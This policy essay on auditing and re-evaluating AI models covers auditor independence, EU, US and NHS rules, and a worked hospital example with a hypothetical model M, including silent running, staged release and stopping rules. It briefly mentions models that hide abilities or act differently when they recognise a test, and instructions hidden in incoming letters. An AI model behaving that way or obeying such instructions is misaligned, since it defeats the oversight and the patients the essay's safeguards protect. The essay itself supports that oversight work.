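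Anthropic was also discussing a role for METR, which would pay for its own participation. Critics, including former White House adviser David Sacks, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Goodfire's position is more awkward because Anthropic invested in it in 2025, as Bak-Coleman notes, and OpenAI considered buying it for over $5 billion, according to a report cited by thezvi. Readers of Goodfire's findings on OpenAI should know about both, though the investment does not show that Anthropic controls Goodfire.

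### Does it matter who pays the auditor?

Pollution auditing provides good experimental evidence on this question. In Gujarat, a state in western India, certain industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year field experiment on 473 plants with the state's pollution regulator, and published the results in 2013.

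The researchers randomly divided the plants into two groups. Plants in the control group kept hiring their own auditors. For the treatment group, the researchers changed several things at once:

1. They assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
3. They had independent engineers repeat a random sample of the measurements.
4. In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

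Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, while the repeated measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. Plants audited under the new system also reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations.

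The trial strongly suggests that auditors who depend on the audited company can make serious misjudgements, and that better incentives can correct much of the problem. It cannot show which change helped most, because the researchers introduced them all together. This matters for AI because some of the changes would be much easier to copy there than others.

Pooled payment would be fairly easy to copy. Under a proposal in Tech Policy Press, frontier AI companies would pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, and the Frontier Model Forum would collect the first contributions. An evaluator's income would then depend less on any single finding. But the Forum represents the developers, so someone else should probably choose which evaluators receive the money. Brundage and colleagues would require funding from outside the audited company only at AAL-3 and above, so the AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits, which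 are feasible sooner, could still depend on the developer's fee.

Random assignment is harder for AI because few organisations can test a frontier model for deceptive behaviour, whereas Gujarat had many firms that could measure smoke. Repeated measurement is harder still. An engineer can put another probe in the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit, but two honest evaluators can get different rates of unauthorised actions for M because they used different tasks. A regulator could still ask a second team to rerun a random sample of each evaluator's tests, which would catch invented or carelessly scored results but not a poor choice of tests.

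The biggest difference between the Gujarat audits and AI evaluations is that the law required Gujarat's plants to be audited, whereas AI evaluators mostly need the developer's permission. METR takes no payment from AI companies but still softened its pilot to preserve its relationships with them, so changing who pays would not have removed that pressure. An AI version of the Gujarat reform would also have to give evaluators a right of access that the company couldn't withdraw after a bad result.

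### What American rules ask an assessor to judge

An audit requirement can concern the developer's organisation, a model, or a particular deployment, and a favourable judgement on one doesn't settle the others.

Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. According to NPR, the companies pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. OpenAI describes its agreements with the four assessors as part of meeting this commitment. The Accord is voluntary, so a company could hire an assessor to answer a narrow question and claim to have complied.

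California's existing law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires disclosure instead of an audit. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, report the extent to which outside evaluators helped assess catastrophic risks. A developer may choose not to use an outside evaluator, but it must disclose that.

Two further California bills took different approaches in the versions that legislators considered in 2025. SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models and applications. A certificate would have given the developer a defence in some lawsuits over injury or property damage, so a mistaken one could have made it harder for an injured person to win compensation. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol on a public state register, but would not itself have required anyone to assess a developer,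 model or deployment.

SB 813 came closest to covering the deployment because it included applications as well as models, but an assessor could still have certified the CV-sorting tool without learning how any employer uses it.

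## What must be evaluated again once the deployment is known?

However much access an assessor has to the developer, someone still has to compare the resulting opinion with the place where people will use the model. Deployment-specific re-evaluation is testing and review in that setting, directed at the conditions of the earlier opinion. It has five steps:

1. List the opinion's conditions and mark each one as met, unknown or breached.
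2. Test again whatever the breached conditions supported.
3. Run the system silently beside the existing practice.
4. Release it in stages, with a rule for stopping.
5. Monitor the conditions for as long as the system is in use.

Suppose a hospital wants to use a hypothetical model, M, to keep its patient records up to date. About 400 letters arrive each working day from family doctors and other hospitals, and clerks copy the new information into the records. A software company has built a product around M that reads each letter and updates the record itself, for example with a new address, a cancelled appointment or a newly discovered allergy.

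### Checking the conditions

| Condition on model M | What the hospital finds | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Same weights | The product uses M through the developer's service. The version name matches the opinion, but the developer has not promised to announce changes | Unknown |
| 2. Filters on | The settings show that the filters are on, but not whether they are the ones the evaluator had | Unknown |
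| 3. No fine-tuning | The software company confirms in writing that it has not fine-tuned M | Met |
| 4. Similar users | The clerks are office staff writing in English, but outsiders write the letters, which are full of medical abbreviations | Unknown |
| 5. About 1% of tasks allow changes | Every task allows changes | Breached |

The hospital should treat an unknown condition as breached until somebody resolves it. Otherwise its staff could keep relying on the opinion by not asking questions. Some unknowns are easy to resolve. The developer can confirm the version and promise to give notice of changes, and the hospital can check the filters by sending a few requests that they blocked during the evaluation.

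The breach of the fifth condition is more serious. M could change records in only 30 of the evaluator's 3,000 tasks, so for this hospital the evidence supports an upper limit of 9.5% on the rate of unauthorised changes, instead of 0.1%. At 400 letters a day, that would allow up to 38 unauthorised changes a day. M would probably make far fewer, but nobody has shown this.

The staff also need to ask, as carmakers do, what the hospital needs that the opinion leaves out. The biggest gap is accuracy. If a letter reports a penicillin allergy and M records a peanut allergy, the error is not an unauthorised action, because M had permission to change that field. The opinion expressly excludes accuracy, so the hospital needs a separate claim about it, with its own limit and tests. The opinion also has no condition on the system prompt. An outsider could hide instructions to M in a letter, a danger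 that was absent from the evaluator's office tasks.

### Repairing the breach

The hospital can change the deployment to fit the evidence, or collect new evidence to fit the deployment.

It could change the deployment so that M only suggests changes to records and a clerk approves each one. M would then never change a record by itself, but preventing unauthorised changes would depend on the clerks. If M's rate of unauthorised suggestions were at the 9.5% limit, the clerks would have to catch about 99% of them to bring the rate down to 0.1%. People who approve hundreds of mostly correct suggestions a day may well stop reading them carefully.

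To collect new evidence, the hospital needs about 3,000 tasks of its own kind in which M makes no unauthorised change. It should fix the number in advance. One failure in about 4,750 tasks also gives a limit of 0.1%, but extending the test to that length after M fails once would give M a second chance to pass. A model that fails in exactly 1 in 1,000 tasks would pass the first test 5% of the time and the extended one another 2.6% of the time, so the hospital could claim only about 92% confidence.

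The evaluator's 30 relevant tasks would shorten the new test by just 1%, and only if changing an office record is enough like changing a patient's. Other parts of the evaluator's work are more useful to the hospital:

- the definition of an unauthorised consequential action, which the hospital can adapt to its own rules
- the software that runs the tasks and detects changes to records
- the list of requests that the filters blocked
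- any findings about dangerous things that M cannot do, as long as the product doesn't give it stronger tools than the evaluator tried.

A hospital can realistically test its own letters and rules, and the way its staff work with the product. If a reviewer needs two minutes to check each task, 3,000 tasks take 100 hours, or two to three weeks of one person's time. Software can shorten this by flagging every change to a field or a patient that the letter doesn't mention. The letters should come from many departments and several months, because 3,000 copies of one clinic's standard letter would amount to little more than a single test.

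Very few hospitals could find out whether M hides an ability, behaves differently when it recognises a test, or had a flaw in its training. The hospital also can't measure very rare failures. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in a million would take about 3 million tasks without a failure, which is about 30 years of the hospital's letters.

This division of work leaves the original opinion useful mainly for things that the hospital can't examine. When the hospital tests the finished product, it tests whatever weights, filters and prompt are inside, so it no longer needs conditions 1 to 3 to be true in the evaluator's sense. It needs the product to stay as it was during that test. For the rate of unauthorised changes, the hospital's evidence largely replaces the evaluator's.

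### Running the system silently

In silent mode, the system receives real work, but its output goes into a log and affects nobody. *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) proposes this for models that make predictions about patients. A hospital first tests the model on its historical data, then runs it in silent mode on current patients and compares the logged output with what happened to them. A hospital without suitable historical data can start with the silent stage.

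In the historical stage, M processes old letters using a copy of the records. The hospital has to restore each record to its state before the clerk's change, or the record would already contain the answer. In the silent stage, M receives each new letter while the clerks work as before, and the product logs the changes M would have made. Eight working days give 3,200 tasks, enough for the whole test if nobody alters the product during that time. Clerks make mistakes too, so a reviewer has to decide which answer is right whenever M and a clerk disagree.

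Youssef and colleagues also recommend fine-tuning the model on data from the silent stage. That may make sense for a model that predicts sepsis, but fine-tuning M would breach the third condition, the only one the hospital had marked as met. The silent run would also no longer be a test of the product that goes live. A hospital that wants to adapt M should do so before running the silent test.

Silent running misses effects that occur only when the output is used. The clerks don't see M's work, so the hospital can't learn whether they would notice its errors. Only humans change the records M reads during silent running, but in live use M will also read records it has changed itself, so an early mistake could lead to later ones.

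### Releasing in stages

The hospital could therefore start in one department, where a clerk approves each of M's changes before the product saves it. In the next stage, M would save changes itself and a clerk would check every one the same day. The hospital would add departments and reduce the checks only after that stage.

Each stage needs a stopping rule that the hospital writes down beforehand, when nobody has a reason to explain a failure away. A rule of stopping at the first unauthorised change would probably stop a model that is ten times better than the hospital's limit requires. If M's true rate is 1 in 10,000, there is a 63% chance of at least one such change in 10,000 tasks, which take about five weeks.

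A better rule is to stop the model at the fourth unauthorised change in 10,000 tasks. A model with a rate of 1 in 10,000 would trigger the rule only about 2% of the time, and a model with a rate of 1 in 1,000 would trigger it 99% of the time. These percentages hold only if someone checks all 10,000 tasks. If the clerks check one in ten, they will find only one failure on average from a model at the limit of 1 in 1,000, and the rule will stop that model about 2% of the time.

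Some failures should not be judged by how often they happen. If M deletes an allergy from a patient's record without permission even once, the hospital should stop immediately and investigate.

The rule also has to allow for the time it takes to stop. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that keeps attacking its own safeguards after release and must act before the estimated risk passes a threshold. The developer assumes that a correction could take a month, so it has to keep the risk forecast for a month ahead below the threshold. Similarly, if the hospital needs five days to bring its clerks back to the old work, M will process another 2,000 letters after the decision to stop. If the clerks have left, the hospital can't stop using M without letting the letters pile up.

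After the last stage, the hospital monitors the conditions as well as the failures, because a changed condition can give an earlier warning. With a limit of 1 in 1,000, the hospital would need weeks to notice from failures alone that M was failing twice as often, but a daily set of fixed test letters may reveal new weights or a missing filter the next morning.

### Who has to do this under the EU's AI Act?

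The AI Act divides the work between three parties. In the example, they are M's developer, the software company and the hospital (if it is in the EU).

| Party | Articles | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | 53, and also 55 if the model poses systemic risk | Document the model and its tests, and tell companies that build on it what it can and can't do. For models with systemic risk, also evaluate and attack the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents |
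| Provider of a high-risk system | 43 | Show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements, and repeat the assessment after a substantial modification |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | 26 | Follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, use suitable input data where it controls them, monitor the system, and suspend use if it presents a serious risk |

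Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider, with the provider's duties, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. Suppose the hospital tells the product to read emergency patients' notes and decide who needs a doctor first. Emergency triage is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the hospital would become a provider and need a conformity assessment. The article also requires component suppliers to agree in writing with the provider of a high-risk system on the information and technical access the provider needs, with an exception for some free and open-source components. The software company could use that agreement to get notice of changes to M's weights.

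No article requires anyone to check each condition of an independent evaluator's opinion. For most of the listed high-risk uses, the provider carries out the conformity assessment without an outside body.

The duties also depend on a system's purpose, which is separate from whether a deployment breaches an evaluator's conditions. Updating addresses and appointments is probably not a high-risk use under the Act. If it isn't, the hospital could raise the share of tasks that involve changes from the evaluator's 1% to 100% without triggering Article 26 or Article 43, even though the limit on failures would rise from 0.1% to 9.5%.

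Even for high-risk systems, most of these duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as triage and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws (National Law Review, July 2026). The duties of model providers, the party furthest from the patient, have applied since August 2025. The two parties closer to the patient will mostly have no duties under the Act for more than another year.

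### The manufacturer's and the hospital's safety cases in the NHS

The health service in England asks for a safety case from both the manufacturers of health IT systems and the organisations that deploy and use them. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that DCB0129 applies to the manufacturers and DCB0160 to the organisations. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* tells both to carry out a risk assessment.

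Under DCB0129, the software company would appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a hazard log and write a safety case for its product. One hazard might be that M updates the wrong record when two patients have the same name. The company could reduce this risk by making M match the date of birth as well as the name, and by telling hospitals that a clerk must resolve unclear matches. The opinion on M would be one piece of evidence in the safety case.

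Under DCB0160, the hospital has its own safety officer, hazard log and safety case. It has to find out whether a clerk is available to resolve unclear matches, including at weekends. It also has to look for hazards the company couldn't know about, such as two clinics using the same abbreviation for different drugs. This is close to the first step of the re-evaluation, and it gives the hospital a more active role than Article 26, under which a deployer mostly follows instructions and watches for problems. But the standards set out a process for managing risk, so a hospital could follow them without running 3,000 tasks if its safety officer accepted weaker evidence.

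The standards are less binding than the guidance for organisations that adopt technology suggests. That guidance, which NHS England last reviewed in January 2023, calls compliance "legally required". According to the more recent review, health and care bodies must "have regard to" the current versions, so they must consider the standards but may depart from them with reason. Changes to the law in July 2025 and February 2026 allow future versions to bind both these bodies and IT providers.

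Those future versions have not replaced the current ones, which date from 2018. NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018) lists DCB0160 as active and gives 11 September 2026 as the closing date of a consultation on revising both standards. In 11 focus groups in 2025, manufacturers, care providers and safety officers all supported keeping the requirements mandatory. All the groups also found important gaps, including in the governance of AI, and wanted stronger monitoring after a system goes live. They considered current enforcement insufficient. The NHS therefore divides the work sensibly for a product like M, but the standards were not written for such products and few people check whether hospitals follow them.

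### Should every hospital test for itself?

Youssef and colleagues want each hospital to validate a model before deploying it and at intervals afterwards. They object to the usual practice of testing a model at one or a few outside hospitals and then treating it as reliable everywhere. Many models use information about how a hospital works as well as about patients' bodies. If a model that predicts readmissions did equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, they write, one would have to ask how that was possible. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons to expect performance to vary: patients differ, measurement procedures differ, and both change over time.

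All of this was about prediction models, but it applies to M too, because the format of the letters, the abbreviations and the rules about who may change what differ from place to place.

The main objection to local testing is the money and staff time it takes. In Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*, Brian Anderson, who leads the non-profit Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), recalls talking to one of the best-resourced hospitals in the United States, which was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. This is a second-hand account of one unnamed hospital, and the figure covers all its oversight of those models, so it is weak evidence about the price of a single local test. But a company that sells software for managing AI told Fierce Healthcare that some health systems are going from 50 AI tools to 100 and then 300. At 100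 hours of checking per tool, 300 tools would take 30,000 hours, or more than 15 people working full-time for a year, without repeating any tests.

*A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (Shah, Halamka and colleagues, 2024) proposed sharing the work through a public-private network of laboratories, which would test models by common methods and publish reports on how the models perform over time and at different sites. Nigam Shah also co-wrote the case for local validation, so the two ideas may be compatible. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *Increased Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, Shah and colleagues also considered local, government and commercial laboratories, and suggested starting with a small number that would try different approaches.

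Mayo Clinic Platform's *Is Your AI Algorithm Ready for Prime Time?* describes a trade-off between local laboratories and a national network. Smaller hospitals would be at a disadvantage if every provider had its own laboratory, but a national network that ignored local needs and ways of working would probably approve algorithms that fall short in practice.

CHAI planned a network of about 30 laboratories but dropped the plan in 2025. As late as October 2024, its members were still discussing who would pay for the tests and how poorer hospitals would get the results. Anderson now calls the idea a misstep and says that doctors and nurses wanted help with monitoring after deployment more than with testing before a purchase. CHAI also lost political support. In October 2025, two senior American health officials wrote that they would not make taxpayers fund assurance laboratories.

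Some smaller shared testing projects continue. Two medical schools have supplied patient data on which the company BeeKeeper AI can test different vendors' algorithms for heart failure, and the American Heart Association is working on a laboratory for predictive AI in heart disease. Both projects cover a narrow field in which the tests can be similar from one hospital to the next. The failure of CHAI's plan is therefore better evidence about funding and organisation than about whether shared testing works.

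For M, a combination of shared and local testing seems best. A shared laboratory could run 3,000 record-changing tasks on the software company's product, much as railway engineers assess a type of use before they assess a particular station. Each hospital could then test M on 300 of its own letters. If M made no unauthorised changes, the hospital's own evidence would support an upper limit no lower than 1% on the rate of such changes, but the test would probably reveal a gross mismatch, such as a letter format that M misreads. The hospital would still have to judge that its letters resemble the laboratory's, and the local test would give it some grounds for doing so.

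### When does an opinion lapse?

The simplest way to end an opinion is an expiry date, such as the six months in the opinion on M. But a date is crude, because the developer could replace M's weights the day after the evaluator signs, or leave everything unchanged for a year.

A list of material changes responds to events instead. A material change is one large enough that someone must review the opinion before anyone relies on it again. The hospital's list might begin like this:

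| Change | What the hospital does |
|---|---|
| The developer replaces M's weights | Returns to silent mode and repeats the 3,000 tasks |
| The software company rewrites the system prompt | Does the same, unless the company has already tested the new prompt on similar letters |
| M gets access to prescriptions | Tests that kind of change separately and keeps the old permissions in the meantime |
| Patients can write to M directly | Treats the condition on users as breached and tests M against people who try to trick it |
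| The hospital halves the number of clerks who check M's work | Reviews the stopping rule, although nothing about M has changed |

Brundage and colleagues accept time limits on an audit's validity, but also propose "live certification", in which validity depends on whether material changes have occurred. Each certificate would name the conditions it rests on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model, along with criteria for a material change. Someone would keep a current record of those conditions, and the ones that can change fastest would need the most frequent checks. After a material change, the certificate would automatically carry a warning or drop to a lower level until a reviewer had looked at it. Developers would tell auditors about changes in advance, and auditors would try not to overreact to small ones.

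Organisations with information-security certificates already have to maintain their controls continuously, and aviation companies must apply to amend an approval when they no longer meet its requirements. But AI developers may update their products much more often, and the effects of an update can be subtle or gradual.

Live certification also needs a way to reach the people who rely on the certificate. The evaluator of M doesn't know that this hospital exists. If the opinion is a document on a website, the hospital may keep using an outdated copy. A public register with the current status of each opinion would help if the hospital's software checked it. The hospital must also decide beforehand what to do when an opinion lapses. If 200 hospitals had to switch M off on the same morning, the interruption could harm more patients than the change that caused it. For most changes, it would be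 safer for clerks to go back to approving each suggestion while someone investigates.

### Why is there no agreed threshold for a material change?

Brundage and colleagues note that AI has no equivalent of the materiality thresholds used in financial auditing, and no consensus on how large a change in capability should trigger a new certification. Accountants can compare an error with a company's profit because both are sums of money, but changes to an AI system have no common unit. One developer may measure the computing power used for further training, as Anthropic does with its 5% rule, while another may use benchmark scores. Neither measure has a known relation to the rate at which M makes unauthorised changes.

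The size of a change also does not reliably predict its effect. Customers can alter a model's behaviour considerably by rewriting a few lines of its system prompt, while a long round of further training on poetry might not change how M handles records.

Measuring the behaviour before and after an update would be more direct, but for rare failures this takes a great many tests. Suppose an update doubles M's failure rate from 0.05% to 0.1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, an evaluator would need about 47,000 tasks for each version, far more than the original 3,000. A smaller comparison can rule out a dramatic increase, but a result of "no significant difference" would be weak evidence that the rate had not risen.

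Finally, whether a change matters depends on the deployment. If M becomes slightly worse at telling apart patients with the same name, the hospital should stop using it, but a company that uses M to sort its own invoices won't be affected. A single threshold for all customers would be too strict for the company or too lax for the hospital. It is probably more useful to decide whether a change is material separately for each opinion, by asking whether the evaluator would have reached the same conclusion, with the same conditions, if the change had been present from the start. This still requires a lot of judgement, and developers have an interest in calling their updates minor.

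### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets manufacturers settle some of these arguments before a change happens. A manufacturer normally needs new permission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Congress authorised an alternative in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. The manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with the device, and if the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without new permission.

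FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out three parts, and the FDA kept them in a new edition in August 2025:

- a description of the specific changes that the manufacturer plans
- a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, with the results that each change must achieve
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the tests will control the risks.

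If M's product were a medical device, its plan might allow the software company to adopt new weights for M only if the new version completed 3,000 record-changing tasks with no unauthorised changes and no loss of accuracy. The company would also have to tell hospitals what had changed.

The manufacturer has a strong reason to keep to the plan. The guidance is not binding, but a device that departs from its authorised plan would generally count as "adulterated" and "misbranded" under American law. The FDA could then seize it or seek a court order against its sale. No AI evaluator has comparable power over a developer that changes a model after receiving a favourable opinion.

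Another FDA rule would be worth copying for live certification. The FDA clears many devices because they are substantially equivalent to an older device. If the older device has a change control plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the older one as it was before any changes under the plan. Otherwise a series of small changes, each acceptable by itself, could produce a device very different from anything the FDA had reviewed. For the same reason, an evaluator should compare the tenth update of M with the version the opinion covered, not with the ninth update.

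Similarly, Article 43 of the EU's AI Act does not require a new conformity assessment for changes to a system that continues to learn after release if the provider determined those changes in advance and documented them for the first assessment.

Few manufacturers have used the American plans so far. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found such plans for only 43 of 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. Of these plans, 72% contained all four elements the researchers looked for, including a plan for notifying users. The researchers call the low use a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers to wider use are still unidentified.

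Changes to general-purpose models are probably harder to specify in advance. A manufacturer of software that finds tumours on scans can state that it will retrain the software on images from a new scanner, but the developer of M may not know what its next round of training will change, and it will change the model for all its customers at once. The software company could still have a plan for its own product, under which it accepts or rejects each new version of M, but only if the developer keeps the old version available while the company tests the new one.

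Fixed tests also become less reliable with repeated use. A version of M that fails in exactly 1 in 1,000 tasks has a 5% chance of passing a test of 3,000 tasks. If the developer submits ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require a longer test after each failure. The company should also draw new letters each time so that nobody can train M on the old ones.
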